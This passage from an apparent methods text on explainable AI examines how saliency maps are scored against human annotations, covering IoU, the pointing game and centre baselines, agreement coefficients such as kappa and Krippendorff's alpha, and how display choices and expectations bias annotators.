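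Another option is to make the highlight as large as the mark. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), in which four annotators selected the relevant passages of short texts, picks as many of the highest-scoring words as the annotators did. The two coverages are then equal, and if $c$ is their common value,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{c}{2 - c}$$

On the grid, a highlight of 20 cells with 12 on the object would have both coverages at 0.60. Its IoU would be 0.43, the same as that of the original 30-cell highlight. Matching the sizes removes the arbitrary threshold, but it hides whether a method tends to highlight too much or too little.

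### Comparing the scores directly

A threshold also discards the differences among a map's scores. Mohseni and colleagues kept them by using the mean absolute error, the average gap between the map's score $s(p)$ and the mask's value $m(p)$ over all $N$ pixels, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} |s(p) - m(p)|$$

For the map in the example and a plain object mask, the errors add up to 5.8 on the object and 19.8 off it, which gives a mean absolute error of 25.6/100, or about 0.26. The error reaches 1.0 only if the map is the exact reverse of the mask, although Mohseni and colleagues write that a map with no overlap would have that error. A map that gives one background cell a score of 1 and every other cell 0 misses the object completely, yet its error is 21/100, lower than that of the map in the example. When objects are small, the mean absolute error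 favours maps that highlight very little. Calculating the errors inside and outside the object separately, as Mohseni and colleagues also did, makes this easier to notice.

They used the measure to find out whether layered masks give different results from plain ones. For 100 pictures of cats and dogs, they scored Grad-CAM maps against both kinds of mask, with one minus the error as the score. The two sets of scores correlated at r = 0.896, so maps that did well against one mask mostly did well against the other. However, the scores differed systematically, and the line that best fitted them was significantly different from the line on which they would be equal. (The published intercept, 0.48, may be a misprint. Together with the slope of 0.896, it predicts impossible scores above 1 against the plain mask for any map that scores above 0.58 against the layered one.)

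Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the layered masks contain additional information. They probably do, but this test is weak evidence for it. A layered mask has lower values at pixels that only some of the ten people marked, and that alone would shift the scores. Other people's ratings of the same maps are stronger evidence, because they agreed better with the layered masks than with the plain ones, though only moderately with either.

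### Pointing at one spot

The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, uses only the highest-scoring pixel of a map. If that pixel lies on an object of the category in question, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The pointing game's final result is the average over categories. It needs no threshold, and a map that highlights only a duck's head scores as well as one that covers the whole duck.

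A high hit rate can be very easy to achieve. In the 2007 test set of PASCAL VOC, always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5%, because the objects are often large and central. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method, scored lower than this with one of the networks in the study, at 68.1%. Pointing at the centre scores only 27.7% in COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the centre's score on the same dataset.

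The original study counted a hit up to 15 pixels outside the object, to be fair to a method whose coarse maps were only 7 pixels across on the shorter side. Scoring also needs a rule for ties, as in the example grid, where ten cells share the highest score and eight of them are on the object. The evaluation software Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied pixels is on the object. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), this favours LIME and other superpixel methods, because hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie in their maps. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of their advantage.

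The pointing game and IoU can rank methods in opposite ways. On Zhang and colleagues' pictures of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, ranked first of nine methods in the pointing game and last by IoU, while RISE did the reverse. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, found a similar conflict between other measures when they compared saliency maps with recorded gaze for birds, chest X-rays and faces. For one type of network, Vision Mamba, the maps could cover almost exactly the area where people looked while their scores had practically no linear correlation with the gaze. Researchers who report only one measure may therefore unintentionally determine which method ranks first.

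### What counts as a good score

A map's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial map and another person's map would score. Das and colleagues measured both for VQA-HAT. They reduced each map to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by value and correlated the rankings, so that 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They tested models from 2015 and 2016 that weight the regions of a picture when computing an answer, and they used these weights as the models' maps.

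| Compared with a person's marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's marks | 0.623 |
| Prediction of where people look when they have no task | 0.497 |
| A bright spot in the centre | 0.458 |
| Maps from two question-answering models | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Random map | 0.000 |

A spot in the centre, which ignores both the picture and the question, matched people's maps much better than the models' maps did. When Das and colleagues left out every human map that correlated positively with the central spot, the models' correlations with the remaining maps fell to between 0.038 and 0.114, and that of the task-free gaze prediction fell to −0.063. Most of the original match therefore came from people's tendency to ask about things in the middle of a picture.

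Researchers still score saliency maps against these marks. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports rank correlations of about −0.20 for two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers in free text. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, obtained 0.250 with a new saliency method and argues that the negative result came from the older method, not the models. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different models and possibly different questions. But Shen also computed maps in six ways for a single model, Qwen2.5-VL, and the correlations ranged from −0.153 to 0.250, so the choice of saliency method alone can determine whether a model seems to agree with people.

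Agreement between people also varies between studies. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people as they described 200 photographs. The rank correlation between two people's gaze maps averaged only 0.25 in one task and 0.27 in the other, far below the 0.623 for unblurring. Christian and colleagues treat these averages as an upper bound and report the models' correlations as percentages of it, so 0.222 becomes 89%. This makes the match sound closer than it is. One person's gaze is noisy, and a smooth map of where people look on average could match each person better than they match each other, which would put it above 100%. The models that scored highest in the study had the more diffuse maps.

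When experts outline the relevant regions, a second group of experts can provide a human score to compare saliency maps against. In a benchmark of chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, and their outlines became the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and chose the single most representative point for each, so the researchers could score radiologists and saliency maps in the same way. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven saliency methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower.

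The second group's best average IoU was 0.72 out of a possible 1, for enlarged hearts. For two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid, Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly higher than theirs. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding. Radiologists who agree on where a problem is can still draw its edge in different places, which lowers their IoU but not their hit rate.

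## Measuring agreement between annotators

Salient ImageNet gives its trash can and crayfish features the same label, although only the crayfish vote was unanimous. Readers can't tell from the labels alone how often another group of annotators would have decided differently. An agreement coefficient summarizes the annotators' consistency in one number, but that number depends heavily on how common each answer is, and annotators can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

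### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of maps on which two annotators give the same answer. With more than two annotators, it is the average of that share over all pairs. It can be high even if the annotators answer without looking at the maps. In the first round of Salient ImageNet, 86% of the features were labelled core. Two workers who answered "main object" at random 86% of the time would agree on about 76% of the features (0.86² + 0.14²).

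Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators exceed this chance level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators answered at random but kept their own proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below that. It suits yes-or-no labels from two people who both judged every map.

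On crowd platforms each map usually gets a different group of workers, and some answers are missing. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of pairs of answers to the same map that differ, and $D_e$ is the share that would differ among pairs drawn at random from all the answers to all the maps. Alpha works with any number of annotators.

### When one answer is much more common

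Suppose two annotators agree on 86 of 100 maps, and each says yes to half of the other 14. Kappa still depends on which answers they agreed on:

| | Both say yes | Both say no | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes | 82 | 4 | 14 | 86% | 0.28 |
| Evenly divided | 43 | 43 | 14 | 86% | 0.72 |

In the first row, each annotator says yes to 89 maps and no to 11, so chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.80. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), which is 0.28 when calculated with the unrounded chance agreement. In the second row, chance agreement is only 0.50. Alpha is almost the same as kappa, at 0.29 for the first row and 0.72 for the second.

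The low kappa in the first row reflects a real problem rather than an artefact. When one annotator in that row says no, the other agrees only 4 times out of 11, compared with 43 times out of 50 in the second row. The annotators in the first row are therefore not reliable for a study that aims to find the maps that miss the object, and the 86% overall agreement does not show this. Researchers can show it by reporting agreement separately for each answer, which in the first row is 92% for yes and 36% for no.

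People judging saliency maps usually give one answer far more often than the other, because most maps of a decent classifier highlight the object. This makes it risky to compare kappas between studies, since equally careful annotators would get a lower kappa on a set with fewer maps that miss the object.

### Ratings, rankings and drawn regions

On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are closer to agreement than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the quadratic version, two ratings $i$ and $j$ on a scale with $k$ points earn a credit of

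$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

On a five-point scale, ratings one point apart receive 94% of full credit, and those three points apart receive 44%. Alpha can weight disagreements in a similar way.

Kendall's W suits rankings. If $m$ people rank $n$ maps, $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that map $i$ receives and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

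W runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means everyone gave the same order. Suppose two people rank three maps A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C. The rank sums of A, B and C are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 0.78. Unlike kappa, W has no correction for chance. Random rankings produce an average W of $1/m$ for $m$ people, which is 0.33 for three people but only 0.03 for 33, so a W of 0.4 from three people is little evidence of agreement.

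Percentage agreement over all pixels is nearly useless for drawn regions, because most pixels are background that nobody marks. The IoU and the F1 score avoid this problem because they ignore pixels that both annotators left unmarked. To measure agreement with the IoU, one annotator's region is used in place of the saliency map. The F1 score is twice the area that both annotators marked, divided by the sum of their two areas.

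### What combining the answers achieves

Suppose that five annotators are each right about 80% of features, core and spurious alike, and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.94$$

An error rate of 6% sounds low, but the errors do most damage to the rarer label. If 140 of 1,000 features are truly spurious, the majority will find 132 of them and wrongly add 50 of the 860 core ones. About 27% of the "spurious" labels are then wrong, compared with 1% of the "core" labels. Requiring four votes out of five for "spurious" reduces the 27% to 5%, but this rule misses 37 of the 140 spurious features. (These figures are an illustration. Salient ImageNet's workers may have been right much more often than 80% of the time.)

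CRAYON kept a map only if two people gave the same answer. If each is right 90% of the time, again independently, both are right on 81% of the maps and both are wrong on 1%. The rule discards the other 18%, where they disagree, and the shared answer is right on 99% of the maps it keeps. If each is right only 80% of the time, the rule discards 32% of the maps and the shared answer is right on 94% of those it keeps, about the same as the majority of five.

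All of this depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that one feature in ten misleads everyone, perhaps because the heatmap covers an animal as well as the wires in front of it. Suppose also that the five annotators are right about 89% of the other features, so that each is still right 80% of the time overall. With 14% of the features truly spurious, as before, the results change as follows:

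| | Independent mistakes | One feature in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Majority labels that are right | 94% | 89% |
| "Spurious" labels that are wrong | 27% | 43% |

Agreement and kappa, the only figures researchers can observe without knowing the truth, have gone up, while the labels have become worse. Extra annotators would not help much, because the majority can never be right on more than 90% of the features. The effect is more extreme for CRAYON's rule. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time would make only shared mistakes, so they would never disagree. The rule would discard nothing, kappa would be 1, and 10% of the labels would be wrong instead of 1%.

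Low agreement is therefore a good reason to distrust individual answers, but high agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right. The left-hand column shows that the majority answer can be fairly accurate even when kappa is as low as 0.21, if annotators' mistakes are independent.

### Agreement in published studies

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2024) reports some of the highest agreement between annotators. Its dataset, PASTA, contains ratings of 20 explanation methods, 14 of which produce saliency maps. The 24 annotators, all based in India, received training and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion. Five of them rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions. Across the six questions, the quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.73, for whether the explanation was easy to understand, to 0.85, for whether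 it was consistent with how the annotator would explain the category.

These kappas compare one annotator with the most common of the five answers, rather than with another annotator. Because the five include the annotator's own answer, the kappas are inflated. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time, for a kappa of 0.38. Draelos and Carin avoided this problem by checking each worker against the other four. Kazmierczak and colleagues say they used the most common answer rather than the average because they had observed "high non-consensus" in the votes. Agreement between pairs of annotators is therefore probably much lower than 0.85 suggests.

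In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, 33 people ranked seven saliency maps for each of 14 combinations of painting and category. Agreement was strong when the category was a distinct object with a clear location. Kendall's W was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, 0.71 for the snake in a painting of Adam and Eve, and 0.62 for the left foot in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*. It was low for "lustful", in a painting of a musician, and for the Sphinx. Participants ranked the maps against their own marks, so a low W can mean that their marks differed or that they judged the match differently. Because 38% of participants left out at least one rank, the study used a statistical model to fill in the missing ranks. This may have raised W somewhat, since such a model builds on patterns in the ranks that people did give.

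Agreement can be much lower when people mark words. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Krippendorff's alpha among the four annotators was 0.66 for ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions, and between 0.29 and 0.41 for the other seven datasets. (A second column, headed "Jaccard distance", appears to contain similarities, because it is highest for the dataset with the highest alpha.) The four annotators had only three texts per dataset in common, so one unusual text could change any of these figures considerably. Each annotator also marked five texts per dataset alone, so the reference for 20 of the 23 texts is one person's opinion. Judging by the alphas, another person would often have chosen different words.

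*An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2013) examined aerial and medical images and did not involve saliency maps. In one task, 13 people marked every pixel they thought belonged to a fissure in an aerial picture of a landslide in the French Alps. They ranged from geomorphologists who knew the site to people with no relevant knowledge, and they spent two to three hours on the picture. All 13 agreed on only 0.7% of the pixels that at least one of them had marked.

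Unanimity among 13 people is a very strict standard. If each of them independently had a 70% chance of marking a pixel, all 13 would mark it only 1% of the time. Fissures are also just a few pixels wide, so a slightly unsteady hand can miss them. Kappa between each fissure annotator and the consensus (the pixels that at least half of the group marked) ranged from 0.37 to 0.66. For five geographers who outlined landslides, which form broad patches, it was 0.82 to 0.91. Expertise didn't explain the disagreement about fissures, because experts and novices did not form separate groups. By another measure, the fissure annotators agreed almost perfectly, with only 1.3% of them in the minority on an average pixel, because nearly all of the picture is obviously not a fissure.

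Lampert and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms for finding such features depended heavily on how the annotators' marks were combined. Majority voting favoured obvious features because people agreed more on dark, high-contrast fissures. The algorithms also found these more easily, so they looked better than they were. The same could happen with saliency maps if the majority's mask kept the conspicuous parts of a picture and dropped the subtle ones, which would benefit a method that highlights whatever stands out. Some methods of combining marks estimate each annotator's reliability together with the true mask, instead of counting votes equally, but their estimates tended to get worse when there were few annotators or the marks differed widely.

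### Computing agreement for Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi give no agreement coefficient in the main text of their paper. They report a check on the 160 spurious features, in which five workers compared heatmaps for the images that activated a unit most strongly with heatmaps for images that activated it less. For 152 features, or 95%, the majority said both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing. But this figure doesn't measure how close the votes were. If every vote had been three to two, pairs of workers would have agreed only 40% of the time. Kappa can't be calculated for Neuhaus and colleagues' search for harmful spurious features either, because the second person reviewed only the features that the first had accepted.

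Readers can calculate agreement for Salient ImageNet themselves from the workers' public answers. These are the votes for 19 of its 5,000 features:

| Categories | Main object | Separate object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badger, bison, cassette player, corn, crayfish, hook, ostrich, pineapple, plastic bag, shoe shop, yurt | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lotion | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Italian greyhound | 4 | 0 | 1 |
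| Trash can | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Walker hound | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monkey | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rock beauty (a fish) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plate | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Can opener | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If "separate object" and "background" count as the same answer, as they do in the final labels, pairs of workers agree 85% of the time and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.61. If all three options count separately, agreement is 81% and alpha is 0.54. The 19 features are not a random sample and probably include too many split votes, so these figures do not estimate agreement across the whole dataset.

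Alpha is sensitive to the rarer answer. Workers agreed unanimously that the highlight for *feature 43* was on the food, not the plate, and that the one for *feature 118* was on the background of the can opener. Without these two features, agreement is still 84%, but alpha drops from 0.61 to 0.41. A coefficient from a small sample of lopsided labels can therefore depend on whether one or two clear negative cases are included.

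Unanimous votes can also hide doubts. All five workers chose "main object" for the bison, *feature 1127*, but they rated their confidence at 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The two least confident workers explained that the highlight also covered the area around the animal.

### Why annotators disagree

The workers' written reasons suggest different causes for the six split votes. Two of the votes seem to include simple mistakes. The only worker who chose "main object" for the rock beauty wrote that the red region "focuses on the background". The other mistake is the single "main object" vote for the monkey. The majority was right about both animals, but if both workers had answered "background", alpha for the 19 features would rise from 0.61 to 0.74. Attention checks help against careless work. Additional annotators also help, because people tend to make mistakes on different items.

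For other features, workers saw the same thing but classified it differently. Two workers who judged the lotion, *feature 799*, wrote that the focus was on the label, but one chose "main object" and the other "separate object". Workers also disagreed about the labels on the trash can, so the likely cause is that the instructions didn't make clear whether a label is part of the object it is stuck to. Hiring more people would show only which interpretation is more popular. Researchers need to run a small pilot, read the workers' reasons and add a rule. If a rule that labels are part of the object had made the votes on both the lotion and the trash can unanimous, alpha would have risen further, to 0.86.

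The remaining two votes concern dogs' legs. Four workers thought the highlight for the Italian greyhound, *feature 103*, was on the dog, and most of them mentioned its legs. The fifth wrote that it was mainly on the background between the legs. Workers disagreed similarly about the walker hound. With heatmaps this coarse, both answers are defensible, and a better definition of "main object" wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Researchers could try a sharper display. If people still disagree, recording the split, for example as 80% of workers seeing the highlight on the dog, is more honest than recording a certain yes.

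Many studies don't collect annotators' reasons for their answers, but they can instead show annotators some of the same maps again after a few days. Annotators who contradict themselves were either careless or looking at an ambiguous map. If several careful annotators contradict themselves on the same map, the map is probably ambiguous. Annotators who repeat their own answers but differ from everyone else are more likely to have understood the question differently.

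None of these checks would reveal a mistake that all annotators make because they lack the knowledge. In the art-history study, participants frequently marked all three mourning women in Botticelli's *Lamentation* as the Virgin Mary, though one of the others is Mary Magdalene. In a painting of a goldsmith's shop, they marked the belt around a woman's hips far more often than the red wedding girdle lying over the ledge. A majority vote would make such mistakes part of the reference, so these categories need annotators who know the subject.

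Sometimes a question about an image has more than one right answer. Ingres's painting contains three left feet. Oedipus is standing on one, the Sphinx's is in shadow, and a severed one lies at the lower edge of the canvas. Most participants apparently noticed only the most prominent foot, which the study attributes to a lack of time for close observation. This may be why they agreed so well on the ranking (W = 0.62) even though the question was ambiguous. A map that highlighted the severed foot would have ranked low, although that is also a left foot. In such cases, researchers can name the foot they mean or accept a map that highlights any of the three.

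## How the map and its display influence the annotator

Annotators can also agree because they are all looking at the same saliency map. Their judgement of a map should depend only on where the highlight lies, but the colour scale can also affect it. A faint halo around a duck may look like part of the highlight in one scale and like background in another. The highlight also directs attention, so a bright patch on the reeds can lead someone to think that the reeds matter. Expectations can affect the judgement too, since someone who would have pointed to the duck's head may approve of any map that highlights it. Researchers can change the colour scale and withhold the map until people have marked the picture themselves, but they can't remove people's expectations.

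### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Most of the 68 user studies in Müller's review used heatmaps, but others showed outlines, blurred pictures or cut-out segments, on top of the photograph or beside it. To find out whether such choices matter, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, gave 90 people 60 trials each. A third of the people saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks, which show only the region above a threshold. All the maps came from Grad-CAM.

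In each trial, participants saw nine versions of one map, with different thresholds or colour ranges, and a picture with the object outlined. They chose every version they thought captured the object. According to the instructions, a good highlight covers most of the object, stays mostly within it and includes its most characteristic parts. The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps. In a third of the trials, the highlight covered at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of the highlight lay on it. In another third, these proportions were reversed, so the highlight stayed mostly within the object but missed most of it. In the rest, both proportions were between 35% and 65%.

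Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object and 2.41 when it covered too little. The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it affected how readily people accepted spill:

| Display | Versions accepted when the map spilled over the object |
|---|---|
| Contours | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 3.90 |
| Mask | 2.63 |

A mask shows the faint edge of a highlight as strongly as its centre, whereas a heatmap lets people dismiss the edge as unimportant. For one picture of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six versions of the saliency map and apparently ignored the dimmer area around the animal. A participant who saw masks accepted only three versions, in which the upper and lower halves of the bear were disconnected.

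People who saw masks also responded less to improvements in the map. When the IoU rose by 0.1, participants accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. All the maps had a low IoU, so these figures don't apply to good maps, where the display probably matters less.

Participants could choose among versions of a map, so the averages are not acceptance rates for an ordinary heatmap shown in a single version. Raising the threshold trims a map that spills over the object, and participants preferred higher thresholds for such maps, so some of the versions they accepted probably fitted the object fairly well. Zhao and colleagues had tried showing one version at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. The many studies that show one heatmap at a time may have the same problem.

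Participants also favoured nearly two-valued maps, in which saliency is high in one area and low everywhere else. The study measured this with entropy, which is low when most pixels have similar values. As entropy rose from 0 to 1, the odds of a participant accepting a given version fell by a factor of about eight for masks and six for contours. However, the study's design may have produced much of this effect. A perfectly two-valued map looks the same at almost every threshold, so anyone who accepts one version should accept nearly all of them, whereas a map with gradual transitions changes with the threshold and only a few versions will fit the object. It is still unclear whether people find nearly two-valued maps more convincing when they see only one version.

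### Smooth maps and blocky maps

Ratings can also depend on a map's texture. Mohseni and colleagues had 200 Mechanical Turk workers rate Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. The workers judged "how good" the AI was at explaining the object, a much vaguer question than whether the highlight is on the object. The researchers counted ten ratings per worker, or about 20 per map.

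The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the maps' scores against the layered masks of what ten people had marked, and at 0.27 with their scores against plain object masks. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for only about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings, so raters were responding mostly to something else or answering inconsistently.

No worker rated any map below 3, although several maps scored less than 0.3 out of 1 against both masks. The pictures behind these maps contained more than one cat or dog, and each map highlighted only one. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that raters paid too little attention to what the maps left out. But one highlighted cat is a good explanation of the label "cat", so the raters may have been right and the scores too low.

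In a second study, workers rated LIME maps for the same pictures and classifier. LIME's superpixels make its maps look chunky, while Grad-CAM's are smooth. Mohseni and colleagues fitted lines to the data. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, a rating of 0.6 on these lines corresponds to an average error of 0.58 for Grad-CAM maps and 0.53 for LIME maps. At a rating of 0.9, the error is about 0.40 for both. Workers thus seem to have been more lenient towards poor Grad-CAM maps than poor LIME maps. The difference is small, though, and separate groups of workers rated the two kinds of map, so one group may simply have been stricter.

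Mohseni and colleagues also concluded that raters penalized missed parts of the object more than highlighted background. Across the full range of ratings, the error from missed object pixels changed by 0.31 and the error from highlighted background by only 0.12. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because if background errors varied less from map to map, they would also change less across the ratings, even if raters cared about both errors equally. But Zhao and colleagues found the same preference with a different method, which makes the conclusion more credible.

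The ratings in PASTA fit this pattern too. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that annotators gave lower ratings to sparser maps, in which a few pixels have most of the saliency (a correlation of −0.14 for consistency with the annotator's own explanation). Sparse maps tend to leave much of the object uncovered. However, the effect is very small, and other differences between the saliency methods could explain it.

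Leniency towards spill is a problem for CRAYON's question about the bird, because annotators who care more about whether the bird is covered may say yes to a map that is mostly on the water. Researchers looking for models that rely on the background will then miss some of the maps they most need to find. It helps to ask separately how much of the object the highlight covers and how much of the highlight lies outside the object.

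### What the map makes people notice

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) measured how saliency maps change which features people mention. Sixty-four participants with a technical background predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's results and listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Half of the participants saw saliency maps for the examples, and a second condition, about numerical scores, was assigned separately. Nobody saw a map for the picture whose result they were predicting.

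The researchers sorted the features people mentioned into those that a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, background or image quality. The first group made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps, but 54.6% of those mentioned by people who didn't. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, tails, bellies and outlines more often, and the background and colour less often, than people without maps.

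This isn't necessarily a bias, because the question was about the network and a map is supposed to provide information about it. Participants with maps also predicted the network's results slightly better (60.7% correct, against 55.1% without maps). But a map can't highlight overall contrast or brightness even if the network depends on them, so people who rely on maps may overlook such attributes. Alqaraawi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the maps drew attention away from general attributes or only added features to people's lists, because either would raise the percentage.

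People who saw maps also gave more similar answers, with a standard deviation of 15.4 percentage points compared with 28.4 for the others. Some of this difference is unavoidable when the average is so close to 100%, but it suggests that a map can increase agreement between annotators by giving them all the same hint. High agreement among people who have seen a map is therefore even weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement among people who haven't.

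Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help. Highlighting words increased their trust in the model's predictions, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

### Maps that match expectations

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. Without a map, people expect a model to choose the same label as they would. When they see a map, they move towards the label whose expected map it resembles most. After cancelling the constants, the theory can be written as

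$$P(c \mid \text{map}) \propto P(c)\, e^{\lambda s_c}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability people give label $c$ before seeing the map, $s_c$ is the similarity between the map and the region people would draw for that label, and $\lambda$ determines how much the similarity matters. Suppose a picture contains a toaster and a quill, and people initially think there is a 30% chance that the model chose "quill". If the similarity is 0.8 for the quill and 0.3 for the toaster, and $\lambda$ is 5, the odds of "quill" increase by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and its probability rises to 84%.

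Yang and colleagues tested this with 89 pictures, of which a standard network had misclassified 59. Participants guessed which of two labels the network had given each picture. Of these, 41 saw no maps and 46 did, while other participants drew the regions they considered important for each label. Without maps, participants chose the true label 73% of the time, as one would expect if they assumed the network would label pictures as they did. Maps raised the share of correct guesses by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. Maps made the guesses worse on 33 of the pictures.

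The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw maps. Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the correlation partly reflects the guesses of the group without maps, which the formula uses as its starting point. A planned comparison, in which the predictions were significantly less accurate without the drawings, is better evidence for the role of expectations. However, the drawings were averages from other people, so the experiment can't show that each participant compared the map they saw with one of their own.

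The theory also suggests how knowing the label might affect the annotator. If people would draw the bird to explain "waterbird", they will probably call a map that highlights the water bad, because it looks like an explanation of something else. This does little harm if they are asked whether the highlight is on the bird, but it matters much more if they are asked whether the map is "reasonable", as in the D-RISE study.

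Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this tendency "explanation confirmation bias". In their main study, 136 people checked an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Some saw words highlighted by a saliency method, and others saw words that people had highlighted in an earlier task, but the instructions attributed all the highlights to the AI. On a five-point scale, participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients, a method based on how the output changes with the input. Pafla and colleagues believe participants preferred highlights that matched their own sense of which words were important. They report having the same reaction themselves when they checked the machine's maps.

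The study didn't test this explanation directly, because it never asked participants which words they would have highlighted. A simpler explanation may be that participants liked being able to find the answer quickly, since highlighting only the AI's answer in the text worked about as well as the human highlights.

PASTA tested this more directly, and the result for saliency maps was negative. Kazmierczak and colleagues asked 15 of their annotators to draw boxes around the parts of a picture that helped them recognise its category. The amount of saliency inside these boxes didn't correlate with the annotators' ratings of the maps, even when they rated how consistent a map was with their own explanation. For explanations made of verbal concepts, such as "beak" or "wheel", ratings correlated slightly with how closely the concepts matched what annotators had written. The measure for saliency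 maps was crude, though, because it added up the saliency inside the boxes without dividing by the map's total, so a map that was bright everywhere could score as high as one confined to the boxes. Together, these studies make it likely that expectations influence how people interpret maps, but they don't establish how much expectations change a yes-or-no label.

### Marking a region after seeing a suggestion

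Seeing a map might also change where people think the relevant region is. CRAYON's annotators all saw the map, while the people who unblurred pictures for VQA-HAT saw none, so neither project can measure this effect. A direct test would randomly assign who sees a map before marking a region. Müller's list of the tasks in 68 studies, compiled from a February 2024 search, includes predicting a model's output and classifying pictures, but not marking an object's region. This is weak evidence that nobody has run such a test, because the review excluded studies in which people only evaluated maps.

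Research on text annotation provides a parallel. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) examined anchoring, the tendency of judgements to move towards a value already seen. Five students with months of training labelled the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned one student to label it from scratch and another to review that student's work. Two more corrected the output of Turbo and RBG, two parsers (programs that analyse grammar). Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting.

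This gave three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser agreed with the reference on both the word's grammatical relation and the word it depends on:

| How the reference labels were made | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Student labelled from scratch, second student reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Student corrected Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
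| Student corrected RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the first standard, but each scored clearly higher when students had started from its own output. Each also gained two or three points when students had started from the other parser's output, presumably because the parsers shared some mistakes that the students didn't correct.

The corrected labels were also worse. When they differed from the human-based ones, a fifth student who didn't know the source of either preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of cases. When a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one of the parsers had proposed, that share rose to between 74% and 85%. These preferences appeared even though the form had a mark on every line to keep reviewers from approving suggestions without thinking.

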